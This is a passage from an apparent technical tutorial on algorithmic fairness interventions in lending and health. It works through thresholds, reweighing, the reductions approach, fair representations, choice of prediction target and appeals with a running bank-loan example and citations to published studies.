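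| Criterion | Threshold in group a | Threshold in group b | Values at t = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 1/2 + t / (2P(a)) | 1/2 − t / (2P(b)) | 0.6 and 0.35 |
| Equal opportunity | P(a, Y=1) / (2P(a, Y=1) − t) | P(b, Y=1) / (2P(b, Y=1) + t) | 0.6 and 0.333 |

The bank uses the smallest t that brings the gap within its limit. In the loan example, t is 0.12 for either exact parity or exact equal opportunity. The 250 people in group a with a score of 0.6 are then exactly at the threshold, so the bank chooses among them by lottery. It accepts 4% of them for parity or 29.3% for equal opportunity, which matches the post-processing rules found earlier by ranking applicants. Equalized odds has two constraints and so needs two parameters like t, but the result is still one threshold per group.

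The price also shows how much accuracy the classifier loses for each further point by which the gap narrows. Zeng and colleagues prove that this loss per point never decreases as the gap narrows. For the bank, closing each of the first 22.5 percentage points of the gap lowers accuracy by 0.08 points, and closing each of the remaining 40 lowers it by 0.12.

They turn the result into one algorithm for each family. H stands for a group's threshold at the current value of t:

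- Fair Up- and Down-Sampling multiplies the share of repayers in each group by 1 − H and the share of defaulters by H, then trains an ordinary classifier. At t = 0.15, with the group sizes unchanged, the base rates become 47.4% and 48.5%. The data that produce nearly equal decisions are therefore not perfectly balanced themselves.
- Fair Cost-Sensitive Classification leaves the data alone and changes the cost of errors. A loan that defaults costs H and a refusal to someone who would have repaid costs 1 − H. In group a, these costs are 0.625 and 0.375.
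- The Fair Plug-In Rule trains a model without any fairness constraint, estimates each applicant's chance of repaying and applies H directly.

Each algorithm measures the resulting gap and adjusts t until the gap meets the limit. The first two must continue or repeat training for every new t, while the third trains only once. The parity thresholds in one of the paper's corollaries are missing a factor of 2 and so move twice as far as they should, so it is worth checking the formula before setting t by hand.

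In a simulation with 10,000 training records, the target was parity and logistic regression was the right kind of model. All three families reached 72.2% accuracy with a gap of 1.3 points, compared with a theoretical optimum of 72.7% accuracy. The theory behind this agreement assumes that the classifier can use the protected attribute, that its probabilities are accurate and that the model can take any form.

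### Restricted models

A model that cannot use all the available information may leave out what a later correction needs. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Srebro, Woodworth and their colleagues construct an example that can be restated in terms of loans. Half of all applicants repay. Group membership matches repayment in 90% of cases, and a second feature, such as having a steady job, matches it in 80%. Among people with the same repayment outcome, having a steady job is unrelated to group membership.

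A learner that outputs only yes or no and is trained only for accuracy will base its decisions on the group and ignore the job, accepting everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Post-processing uses only the group and this decision, which carry the same information, so it can reach equalized odds only by treating everyone alike, with an accuracy of 50%. A rule based on the job would have satisfied equalized odds with an accuracy of 80%.

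Accurate scores would have prevented the problem. In the favoured group, people with a steady job have a 97% chance of repaying, and those without one have a 69% chance. In the other group, the figures are 31% and 3%. If the scores equal these probabilities, thresholds of 0.8 in the favoured group and 0.2 in the other give the same decisions as the rule based on the job.

If the bank's model may use only one variable, however, even a score won't help, because the most accurate variable is still the group and the score contains nothing else. The best fair one-variable model has a squared error of at most 0.16, compared with 0.25 after correction. Training with a fairness constraint would choose the job, and so would reweighing, since the weights remove the link between group and repayment and leave the job as the only useful variable. A bank that uses a short scorecard should therefore try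 an intervention before or during training, even if thresholds would be simpler.

Srebro and colleagues propose a combination in which the bank trains with an approximate fairness constraint on half of its data, then uses the other half to correct the remaining disparity.

### Group-blind decisions

If the bank cannot use A when it decides, it cannot set a separate threshold for each group. The optimal rule instead weights each group's threshold by the probability that the applicant belongs to that group, as LinearPost does. Hou and Zhang show that, for equal opportunity, the direction of the resulting shift depends on which group the applicant's features suggest, and its size depends on how strongly they suggest it.

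The three routes can still produce the same classifier in theory. If errors cost H and 1 − H, as in Fair Cost-Sensitive Classification, a group-blind learner that minimises the total cost uses exactly this averaged threshold. The scale of the weights now matters as well as their ratio, because the same decision applies to members of both groups. Reweighing leads to a somewhat different rule because its weights add up to 2.1 in group a and 2.34 in group b, whereas the two costs add up to 1 in each group.

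Losing A has a larger effect. In the earlier examples, neither reweighing nor a penalty with λ = 0.15 changes any of a group-blind model's decisions, whereas group-specific thresholds nearly close the gap. If a group-blind reweighed model were compared with group-aware thresholds, most of post-processing's apparent advantage would come from the use of A.

### Small samples

The equivalence holds for the true probabilities, but each route estimates them from data differently, so their results can differ. When Zeng and colleagues trained small neural networks on the COMPAS data with a target gap of 6 percentage points, the average gap on test data was 5.6 points with sampling and 8.7 with unequal costs.

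Weighting records and discarding them also give different results. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) examines how to equalise the error rates of a common and a rare class when retraining only the last layer of a network. With unlimited data, the right weight for the rare class is the ratio of the class sizes, which is 4 if the rare class makes up 20% of the records. With one input to that layer for every five records, the paper's formula gives a weight of 7. With more than two inputs for every five records, no weight equalises the error rates. Discarding records from the common class also equalises them, but raises both because less data remains. The formula assumes idealised data and a squared loss, though experiments with images showed the same tendency.

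In-processing has its own problem when few records include the protected attribute. *FRAPPE* (2023) reports an experiment on the census income data in which only 0.1% of the original training records were available with that attribute. The fairness penalty quickly fell to almost zero on the training data, while the gap in false positive rates on the test data kept growing.

No route can guarantee exact fairness from a sample. Srebro and colleagues give a test that distinguishes a classifier with no gap between groups in its true and false positive rates from one with a gap of at least ten percentage points. With the bank's mix of groups and labels, their guarantee at 95% confidence requires about 86,000 records, which is a conservative figure but far more than the bank's 1,000.

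### Weights in highly flexible networks

Weights matter because a model has to make some mistakes, and the weights determine which mistakes add least to the training loss. This doesn't apply to a network that can fit every training label. No model can do that in the loan example, because people with the same profile have different outcomes. But with hundreds of features, almost every record is unique, so a network may be able to fit them all.

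Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a strong effect early on, but after 1,000 passes through the data the effect had disappeared for most ratios. It also disappeared when they deliberately made 5% of the labels wrong. Removing images of one class did change the predictions, so weighting and sampling had different effects even though they share the same objective on average.

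The likely explanation comes from linear models. Once such a model has separated the classes, further training lowers the loss by making its predictions more confident, and the records closest to the boundary come to dominate the loss. The final boundary then depends on where those records are, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, extended the theory to neural networks. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same fading effect in a replication.

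Weights can still work if training ends early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on images of four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to separate the two rare digits only at step 183, long after the common ones. With weights, it had learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the weights change the order of learning but not the end point. The effect of the weights can also take a long time to fade. In one of Byrd and Lipton's experiments, this took more than 100 passes through the data for a language model that people usually train for three or four.

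Penalising large parameters preserves some of the weights' effect, but the strength of the fairness intervention then depends on a setting unrelated to fairness. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) shows that the weights also keep their influence under a different loss function, if the loss on confident, correct predictions shrinks more slowly than the usual logistic loss does.

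As the Fairlearn tests showed, a constraint on error rates also stops working once a model fits every training label. In *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) found that a penalty on error rates had almost no effect on large image networks either. Stopping training early helped, as did flooding, which keeps the training loss from falling below a set level.

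A bank can test whether reweighing affected its network by training it twice, with and without the weights, and comparing the decisions on held-out records. If the decisions differ no more than they do between two runs with different random starting points, the weights had no detectable effect, even if the documentation correctly states that the bank applied reweighing.

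## Methods that belong to more than one family

In the loan example, reweighing, a penalty and group-specific thresholds are separate interventions that lead to the same decisions. Some other methods combine steps from several families. They may train a model to produce data, change the data after every round of training, or edit an already trained model. A bank can break such a method into its steps to see what access to the learner it needs, what it has to store and when it must know an applicant's group.

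### Learning fair representations

A fair representation is a new version of people's features that keeps useful information but hides their group. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the idea. Its method, usually called LFR, learns a small number of prototypes, which are artificial typical customers, and describes each person by the probability of belonging to each prototype. This probability is higher for prototypes closer to the person's features.

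*Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) gives the loss that LFR minimises:

L = λx × Lx + λz × Lz + λy × Ly

- Lx is the encoding loss. It grows as the features reconstructed from the prototypes move away from the original ones.
- Lz is the fairness loss. For each prototype, it takes the difference between the groups' average probabilities of belonging to it, and it adds up these differences. It is zero under demographic parity.
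- Ly is the prediction loss. It grows as labels predicted from the prototypes depart from the recorded ones.

The three λ values set how much each part counts.

Suppose the bank uses two prototypes, one for strong applicants and one for weak ones. If LFR assigned everyone with a score of 0.6 or 0.8 to the strong prototype, that prototype would contain 75% of group a and 12.5% of group b, and Lz would be 0.625 + 0.625 = 1.25. LFR could reduce Lz to zero by, for example, assigning to the strong prototype everyone in group a with a score of 0.8, a random 4% of those in group a with 0.6, and everyone in group b with 0.4 or above. The strong prototype would then contain 35% of each group.

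The new dataset has one feature, whose value is strong or weak. Of the 350 people in the strong prototype, 234 would repay (67%), compared with 246 of the 650 in the weak one (38%). An ordinary learner trained on this feature would lend only to people in the strong prototype. This gives exact parity and an accuracy of 63.8%, the same as with the parity thresholds.

LFR therefore has a training step with a fairness penalty, like an in-processing method, and outputs a dataset, like a pre-processing method. AIF360's version outputs new labels as well as new features, which is how it could relabel every German credit applicant as a good risk in the FairPrep benchmark. The bank also has to run the mapping on every new applicant, so part of the method stays in use after training.

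### Who uses the representation

The case for calling LFR pre-processing is that its representation can be reused for other classification tasks, which Zemel and colleagues present as an advantage. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) describes the result as a de-biased dataset that other parties could in principle use without risk of disparate outcomes, provided no link remains between the new features and the protected attribute. The loan example meets this condition. Its new feature has two values, so only four decision rules are possible, and each selects the same share of each group.

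But the feature is of little use to another team, such as one that wants to predict who will take out a mortgage. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) shows that this problem is general. If researchers judge a representation by a single task, they can replace it with the finished yes-or-no prediction for that task and report the same accuracy and fairness, so representation learning judged this way is in-processing with an extra step.

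One benchmark uses census and health data to test whether fair representations can be reused for new tasks. Each dataset has one task available during training and four that are not. The methods did reasonably well on new tasks closely related to the training task and consistently worse on weakly related ones. Some of the supposedly fair representations led to more unfairness than ordinary training. Methods that relied more on preserving general information transferred better on average, yet many prominent methods set the weight of the loss term for preserving it to zero.

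The λ values therefore affect which family best describes the method. Fair versions of principal component analysis, which compresses many features into a few, are clearly pre-processing. *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (2023) describes a version by Olfat and Aswani that keeps the compressed data as close to the original as possible while limiting the differences between the groups' means and covariances. This version doesn't need labels or a classifier.

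Other methods train the representation and the classifier together. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes a common design in which one model predicts the label from the new features and an adversary predicts the group from the same features. Training adjusts the mapping that produces these features to improve the label predictions and worsen the group predictions. The adversarial debiasing of Zhang and colleagues is similar, but its adversary receives the predictor's output.

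Hu, Iosifidis and colleagues (2020), in *FairNN*, use a penalty instead of an adversary. Their network compresses each record, reconstructs it and predicts its label from the compressed version. The loss has four parts:

- the reconstruction error
- the difference between the groups' compressed records
- the classification error
- a penalty for violating equalized odds

Hu and colleagues call this in-processing because they change the network's objective. Hort and colleagues count it as both pre-processing and in-processing. The penalty on the compressed records treats each group as normally distributed, so it compares only the groups' means and covariances. The bank can look for other differences between the groups by running the same classifier test as after adversarial debiasing.

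### The reductions approach

In the reductions approach, the data changes after every round of training. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, describe it as a game between two players. One player chooses a classifier that keeps errors and fairness charges low. The other sets the charges and raises them wherever the classifier violates the fairness constraint. In practice, the first player is an ordinary learner that accepts sample weights, and the second is an update formula. For demographic parity, each round works as follows:

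1. For every record, calculate the cost of lending and the cost of refusing. A wrong decision costs 1. Lending also carries a charge that depends on the group, positive for the group with too many loans and negative for the other.
2. Give the record the label of the cheaper decision, and a sample weight equal to the difference between the two costs.
3. Train the learner on these labels and weights.
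4. Measure the selection rates and adjust the charges.

The charges must average zero over all records, so a charge of 0.2 in group a requires a charge of −0.3 in the smaller group b. The table shows the resulting training data.

| Group and label | Cost of refusing | Cost of lending | New label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, repaid | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| a, defaulted | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
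| b, repaid | 1 | −0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| b, defaulted | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

So far, only the weights have changed. A label changes once a charge is above 1 or below −1. With a charge of −1.2 in group b, lending to a defaulter there would cost −0.2 and refusing would cost 0, so the record would get a positive label with a weight of 0.2.

In the first round the charges are zero, and a group-aware learner produces the original rule, with selection rates of 75% in group a and 12.5% in group b. The charge in group a then rises. Above 0.133, the learner also lends to people in group b with a score of 0.4. Above 0.2, it stops lending to people in group a with a score of 0.6. Group b now has the higher selection rate, 35% against 33.3%, so the charge falls until the learner resumes lending to people in group a with a score of 0.6. From then on, the rounds alternate between the rules with and without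 those loans.

The final classifier averages all the rounds by drawing one of the stored models at random for each applicant, and the bank follows that model's decision. As the number of rounds grows, the draw approaches a 4% chance of the rule that accepts scores of 0.6 in group a and a 96% chance of the rule that rejects them. This is the same lottery as in the parity thresholds, but it arises here without anyone setting a threshold.

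The loop has elements of all three families. The learner receives changed data, each change depends on the model from the previous round, and a model drawn at random from the finished ones makes the decision. Agarwal and colleagues compare their approach with pre-processing and post-processing wrappers, which also treat the learner as a black box. Hort and colleagues classify it as in-processing and list it under both constraints and adversarial learning, presumably because of the two players.

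Reweighing is one of the settings such a method can test. For equalized odds, the charges depend on the recorded label as well as the group, and must average zero among repayers and among defaulters separately. In group a, charges of 0.2 for repayers and 0.3 for defaulters give weights of 0.8 and 1.3. In group b, the matching charges of −0.6 and −0.257 give weights of 1.6 and 0.743. These are exactly the reweighing weights. Agarwal and colleagues note this overlap, and also that the weights are among those searched for equalized odds, even though reweighing aims at demographic parity.

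A bank that does not want to randomize its decisions can use a grid search, which trains one model for each of many fixed penalty settings and keeps the one with the best balance of accuracy and fairness. With two groups, the search varies one penalty for demographic parity and two for equalized odds. With four groups, it would vary three and six, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too much computation.

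They tested the loop on four datasets of 7,918 to 60,420 records, using logistic regression and boosted decision trees. It generally matched or beat the alternatives on test data. For demographic parity, reweighing balanced accuracy and fairness well but often left a substantial gap between groups, and massaging was frequently worse than another available model on both measures. Post-processing removed the gap, sometimes with more errors. However, it could target only exact equality, whereas the loop could target a gap of any size. Cruz and Hardt later removed this difference by relaxing the post-processing constraint.

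The finished models do not need the applicant's group as an input. Agarwal and colleagues included it in their tests so that post-processing would not have an unfair advantage. A bank that leaves it out will probably get a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness than they did.

### Relabelled decision-tree leaves

Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy's method, which relabels the leaves of a trained decision tree, is simpler in structure because it does not change the data or train the tree a second time. Hort and colleagues describe it as repeatedly picking the leaf whose relabelling improves fairness most per unit of accuracy lost.

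Suppose the bank's tree is group-blind and has one leaf for each of the four scores.

| Leaf | Change of decision | Gap closed (percentage points) | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Refuse to lend | 56.7 | 18.6 | 3.0 |
| 0.4 | Refuse to lend | 5.8 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | Lend to refuse | 31.7 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| 0.8 | Lend to refuse | 30.8 | 12.6 | 2.4 |

The first leaf to change is the one with a score of 0.6. The bank then lends only to people with a score of 0.8, and the gap falls from 62.5 to 30.8 percentage points. The leaf with a score of 0.2 has the next highest ratio, but changing it would reverse the gap, with selection rates of 41.7% in group a and 67.5% in group b. The bank would also lend to the people with the highest and lowest scores and refuse everyone in between. Because the procedure handles one leaf at a time, the bank should check the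 final list of leaves before it uses the tree.

If the tree also splits on the applicant's group, it has eight leaves and the procedure works much better. The procedure first accepts people in group b with a score of 0.4, then refuses those in group a with a score of 0.6. This produces the same 340 loans as before.

Relabeling the leaves of a trained decision tree is usually called post-processing. That term is often taken to mean that a method needs only a model's outputs, but relabeling requires access to the tree itself. A bank that buys scores from a vendor can set thresholds but can't relabel leaves. Alves, Bernier and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Fairness Notions and Related Tensions*, address this by dividing post-processing into transparent-box methods, which change a model's decision boundary, and opaque-box methods, which change the resulting labels. Some researchers call changes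 to a trained model intra-processing.

In the same paper, Kamiran's team also proposed the fairness-aware splits described earlier, which act during training. Hort and colleagues therefore count the paper under both in-processing and post-processing. A bank can usually use either method alone.

### Pipelines that combine interventions

LFR and the reductions approach cannot be divided into independent interventions. The reductions approach without its loop, for instance, is only a weighted training run. The bank can, however, remove one intervention from a combined pipeline and the others still work.

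Alves and colleagues put both kinds into a fourth category, hybrid-processing. They include LFR because it produces a representation by optimising a loss. Their other two examples are pipelines:

- FAE, a fairness-aware ensemble, balances the training data by sampling, trains several boosted classifiers and then moves their decision boundary towards equal opportunity.
- FixOut uses an explanation method to list the features that matter most to a model. If the list contains more than one sensitive feature, it drops such features and builds an ensemble.

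A model passes FixOut's fairness test if the list contains no sensitive features, but a model that uses none of these features can still discriminate through region or income.

Combining interventions can also overcorrect. In the loan example, reweighing alone leads to the 340 loans, and so does reject-option classification with a margin of 0.2. Suppose the bank uses both. In the group-aware reweighed model, people in group b whose original score was 0.2 now score 0.35, which is inside the uncertain band from 0.3 to 0.7, so the bank would approve all of them. Selection rates would be 33.3% in group a and 100% in group b, and accuracy would fall to 48%.

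The bank can avoid this by choosing the margin after reweighing, using records that were not used for training. Even then, it gains nothing from combining the two methods in this example. Reweighing shifts the scores but keeps their order within each group, so group-specific thresholds can produce the same decisions with or without reweighing.

An earlier intervention can improve on thresholds only if it changes how the model ranks people within a group, as in Srebro and colleagues' example of a model limited to one variable. But each step needs data. If the bank trains on half of its 1,000 records and corrects on the other half, each step has about 60 repayers from group b.

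Hu and colleagues argue that it is better to correct the representation and the classifier together, because a learner may still pick up discriminatory patterns from a corrected representation. They report that FairNN did better than a fair classifier without the constraint on the representation, and better than a fair representation trained without a classification goal. These results support using both penalties in one network, but because the network was trained with both at once, they are little evidence about combining interventions developed separately. The design also adds two settings to tune, one for each fairness penalty.

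### How many papers span several families

Of the 341 papers that Hort and colleagues surveyed, 47 span more than one family. Their totals of 123 papers for pre-processing, 212 for in-processing and 56 for post-processing therefore add up to 391, which is 50 more than the number surveyed, because some papers count more than once. They first write that 70 papers investigate several types of method, but their detailed discussion shows that this figure includes papers with several techniques from the same family, such as two kinds of pre-processing.

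| Families in one paper | Papers |
|---|---|
| One only | 294 |
| Pre-processing and in-processing | 25 |
| In-processing and post-processing | 15 |
| Pre-processing and post-processing | 4 |
| All three | 3 |

Each of the 44 papers in two families adds one to the total, and each of the three papers in all three families adds two, which accounts for the 50. About 14% of the papers therefore span several families, not the 21% one would infer from the figure of 70.

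Even the 47 are not all pipelines. One of the three papers listed under all three families, by Calders and Verwer (2010), studies naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the features as independent once the label is known. Hort and colleagues describe the paper's three approaches as successive steps: add a variable for unbiased labels, train a model for each group, then adjust the probabilities. Romei and Ruggieri describe them as separate approaches, where two modify the learning algorithm and the third adjusts the finished model. Similarly, the 70 include Kamiran and Calders's paper on massaging, reweighing and sampling, which a bank would use as alternatives.

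The count also misses some mixed methods. The reductions approach appears only under in-processing, although it changes labels and weights. Hort and colleagues count a method by Li and colleagues as both pre-processing and post-processing because it applies the same change to the training data and to new data. By that standard, the disparate impact remover should also count twice, because the bank must repair new applicants' features as well, but it appears only under pre-processing. The figures reflect how the surveyors classified papers and are a poor guide to how often organisations combine interventions.

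### Disagreements between surveys

*What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) uses the same three families as Hort and colleagues but classifies some methods differently.

| Method | Hort and colleagues | Other placements |
|---|---|---|
| Calders and Verwer's latent labels | Pre-processing | In-processing (Romei and Ruggieri) |
| Dwork and colleagues' similarity constraint (2012) | In-processing | Pre-processing (Tang and colleagues); no family (Romei and Ruggieri) |
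| LFR | Pre-processing | Pre-processing (Tang and colleagues); hybrid (Alves and colleagues) |
| FairBatch | In-processing | Pre-processing (Alves and colleagues) |
| Calibrated equalized odds | In-processing and post-processing | Post-processing (AIF360) |

A latent variable is one that the data does not record. Calders and Verwer used one to represent the label each person would have had without discrimination. They estimated it by alternately guessing the missing labels from the current model and refitting the model to those guesses. The method has been classed as pre-processing because the estimated labels can be seen as an extra column in the dataset, and as in-processing because their values come out of the training process.

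Dwork and colleagues require that similar people receive similar predictions. A bank using this method first defines a distance between applicants. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of getting a loan may differ by at most ten percentage points. This is a constraint on the classifier, so in-processing seems the natural label. Tang and colleagues classify the method as pre-processing but do not explain why. Their reason may be that it maps people to probabilities that someone else could use as data. Romei and Ruggieri discuss the method only after their list of strategies.

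FairBatch measures unfairness during training and changes how many records from each group go into the next batch. Alves and colleagues link it to reweighing because it works through sampling. But the sampling depends on the current model, as the weights do in the reductions approach, which they count as in-processing, so it is hard to reconcile where they place the two methods.

Calibrated equalized odds, a method by Pleiss and colleagues (2017), starts with a separate classifier for each group. It then replaces the scores of a random share of people in one group with that group's average score. Hort and colleagues count the separate classifiers as in-processing and the replacement as post-processing. AIF360 includes only the replacement of existing scores, so its post-processing label fits the software, though not the whole method.

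### Labelling the main step

The labels are still useful despite these disagreements. By Hort and colleagues' count, 86% of the papers fit into one family, and for many of the others a label can still identify the step that reduces the disparity most. The bank can find that step by asking which change it would have to undo for the original disparity to return.

Removing the fairness intervention from a tree with relabelled leaves would restore the leaves' old decisions, so post-processing is a reasonable description. Removing it from the reductions approach would mean setting the fairness penalties to zero and no longer updating them between rounds. Because that updating happens during training, in-processing describes the approach better than pre-processing does, even though the learner only ever sees altered data.

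Which label suits LFR depends on how the bank uses it. If a central team gives the new features to several other teams, each with its own ordinary learner, pre-processing is the useful label, because those teams can keep their learners but the disparity would return if they went back to the original features. If the bank uses the representation for a single lending model and discards it afterwards, in-processing is more accurate. In FairNN, removing either fairness penalty leaves the other in place, so there may be no single main step.

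## Interventions that fit none of the three families

The methods described so far start from a dataset, a learner and a way of making decisions, and change one or more of them. Caton and Haas organise their survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* around the three families but note that not all approaches fit. A bank, for example, also decides what to predict, which of several trained models to use and what happens to the applicants it refuses. Any of these choices can change who gets a loan.

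Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, list the stages at which such choices arise. The stages run from deciding whether machine learning suits the problem, through formulating the problem, collecting data, modelling and testing, to fitting the system into an organisation. If a model has an undesirable disparity, they recommend looking for choices at any stage that contributed to it and trying alternatives. Most of the research they surveyed concerns modelling, and much less of it addresses problem formulation, deployment and monitoring.

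### Choosing what to predict

US health systems use commercial algorithms to select patients with complex health needs for programmes that offer extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used algorithm that predicted future health costs rather than health needs. Black patients have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on equally sick white patients. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

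These figures measure the size of the disparity, not the effect of retraining the algorithm. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) reports that the 2019 study also found gains in accuracy and equity from predicting a more direct measure of medical need. The findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

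The usual checks would probably have missed the problem, because they compare scores with the recorded label, in this case cost, and the scores predicted cost equally well for Black and white patients. Group-specific thresholds could have brought more Black patients into the programmes, but within each group the algorithm would still have ranked the most expensive patients above the sickest.

A bank has a similar choice. Suppose it labels a loan a default if any payment was more than 90 days late. Suppose also that 24 of the 240 recorded defaulters in group a and 70 of the 280 in group b later repaid in full. If the bank predicts eventual repayment instead, the base rates become 64% and 47.5%, and the gap between them shrinks from 30 to 16.5 percentage points.

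Suppose also that 20 of those 70 people had a score of 0.4. Then 56 of the 90 members of group b with that score count as repayers, or 62%, and a bank using a group-aware model trained on the new label would lend to all 90. If no other profile crosses the threshold, group b's selection rate rises from 12.5% to 35%, while group a's stays at 75%. Unlike massaging, changing the target makes no record false. But late payments cost money, so the bank should change the target only if eventual repayment is closer to what it wants to know.

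A team can compare several possible prediction targets before collecting much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a metric for this purpose, called AEquity, on the health-cost problem. The test used 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, with equal numbers of Black and white patients. It compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as targets, and the paper reports that a sample of this size is enough to find the least biased of the three.

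Sometimes it is better not to automate the decision. In an article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus describe two warning signs. One is that demographic characteristics influence nearly all the information the model would use. The other is that earlier attempts to remove a bias failed because people changed their behaviour in response.

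### Collecting records and features

Collecting more records adds information about repayers in group b, whereas reweighing only makes the existing 120 count for more. With 480 repayers instead of 120, the margin of error on a true positive rate of 56.7% would fall from about nine percentage points to about four and a half.

The hardest records to collect are those of people the bank refuses, because it never learns whether they would have repaid. It could approve a few of them at random. If it lent to one in ten of the 350 people it refuses in group b, it would make 35 more loans, and about 26 would default. Those defaults would harm the borrowers as well as the bank, so it would be sensible to start with small loans to applicants who score just below the threshold.

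Adding a feature to a model can even make its predictions less accurate. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove this for models trained on a proxy, a recorded label that differs systematically from the outcome of interest. In the simplest case, predictions of the true outcome get worse if, among people who are alike on the other features, the added feature is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse.

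The main example is a model that predicts arrests in order to estimate crime. Two people may have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police detect a larger share of offences there, so this person has probably committed fewer crimes. If the neighbourhood itself has little influence on behaviour, this person is also less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses the neighbourhood therefore gets better at predicting arrests and worse at predicting crime.

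Nobody can check the condition without knowing something about the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had data on 25,918 felony arrests but none on undetected crime, so they simulated it. In the simulations, leaving out the neighbourhood helped or hurt depending on how they assumed it was linked to crime.

The health data did include a measure of need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict costs. One used 150 features, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic characteristics. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more of these patients and more Black patients. The data were synthetic, built to resemble the original records without identifying anyone.

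Irrelevant features can have a similar effect. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These features mainly show that someone uses a lot of health care, so the model may work less well for people who rarely see a doctor.

Dropping a column from an existing dataset can count as pre-processing, just as deleting the protected attribute does. Collecting a new feature, or records of new people, is harder to classify as pre-processing.

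### Choosing among trained models

An organisation can also train several ordinary models and use the one with the smallest disparity. Black and colleagues describe a case from consumer lending. In 2020 the lender Upstart agreed with the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and the law firm Relman Colfax to have its model investigated. The NAACP was concerned about education-related features, such as the name of an applicant's college. The investigators found a legally relevant difference between the selection rates of Black and white applicants. Under US law, a company may then have to adopt a less discriminatory model if one performs equally well.

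The investigators examining Upstart's model ruled out the standard fairness methods, apparently because using race to set thresholds or train a model could be illegal. Instead they trained models on different subsets of the features and compared the disparities, using race only to evaluate the finished models. They found a less discriminatory model, but it performed somewhat worse, and there is no settled standard for how much worse a model can perform and still count as equivalent. The search also took so long that Upstart had updated its model before the search ended.

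Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so an undirected search is slow. Black and colleagues think that tools for locating the source of the disparity might have led to a better model sooner. That is plausible, but the case doesn't test it.

Models can differ even if they use the same features and settings. In *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks*, Savani, White and Govindarajulu (2020) trained a network ten times on each of three datasets, changing only the random starting point. The table gives the average and standard deviation over the ten runs, in percentage points.

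| Dataset and protected attribute | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true positive rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, sex | −19.8 ± 1.1 | −8.2 ± 1.7 | 85.5 ± 0.2 |
| Bank marketing, age | 4.7 ± 1.5 | −0.9 ± 5.1 | 90.1 ± 0.2 |
| COMPAS, race | 16.8 ± 1.6 | 19.4 ± 2.7 | 66.9 ± 0.6 |

Savani and colleagues say the gaps vary ten times as much as accuracy, but in these figures they vary between about 3 and 25 times as much. A bank could therefore reduce a gap with almost no loss of accuracy by choosing among such runs, though often not by much. The best of ten runs typically lies about one and a half standard deviations from the average. In the census data, that would narrow the nearly 20-point gap in selection rates by less than two points. The chosen model will also tend to look better than it is, because its low gap is partly luck, so the bank should measure the gap again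 on records it didn't use to choose the model.

### Appeals, human review and the consequences of a decision

After deployment, the bank can change outcomes without modifying the model. For example, it could let refused applicants appeal by submitting further evidence, such as a record of rent payments. Suppose appeals succeed for half of the refused applicants who would repay and a tenth of those who would default.

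| | Before appeals | After appeals |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, group a | 86.1% | 93.1% |
| True positive rate, group b | 26.7% | 63.3% |
| Accuracy | 70.4% | 73.7% |

The gap in true positive rates halves and accuracy rises. Changing the thresholds could not achieve both, because thresholds only use the information already in the scores, while an appeal adds new information. The result depends on who appeals. If only a quarter of the refused repayers in group b appealed successfully, for example because fewer of them knew about the procedure, their group's true positive rate would reach only 45%. The bank should therefore count appeals and successes by group.

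Human review before the decision can add information too, but it can also bring back the prejudice that made past approvals a poor label. In a classroom exercise that Black and colleagues describe, students often proposed human oversight as a remedy without considering the consequences of leaving the final decision to people. A bank can check the effect of review by comparing the officers' decisions with later repayment, separately for each group.

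It can also change what a refusal means. If everyone with a score of 0.4 received a small loan instead of nothing, 100 people in group a and 90 in group b would benefit. Whether this narrows the gap depends on what counts as the favourable decision, which has to be settled before the usual criteria can be applied. If only full loans count, the selection rates stay at 75% for group a and 12.5% for group b. If small loans count as well, the rates rise to 91.7% and 35%.

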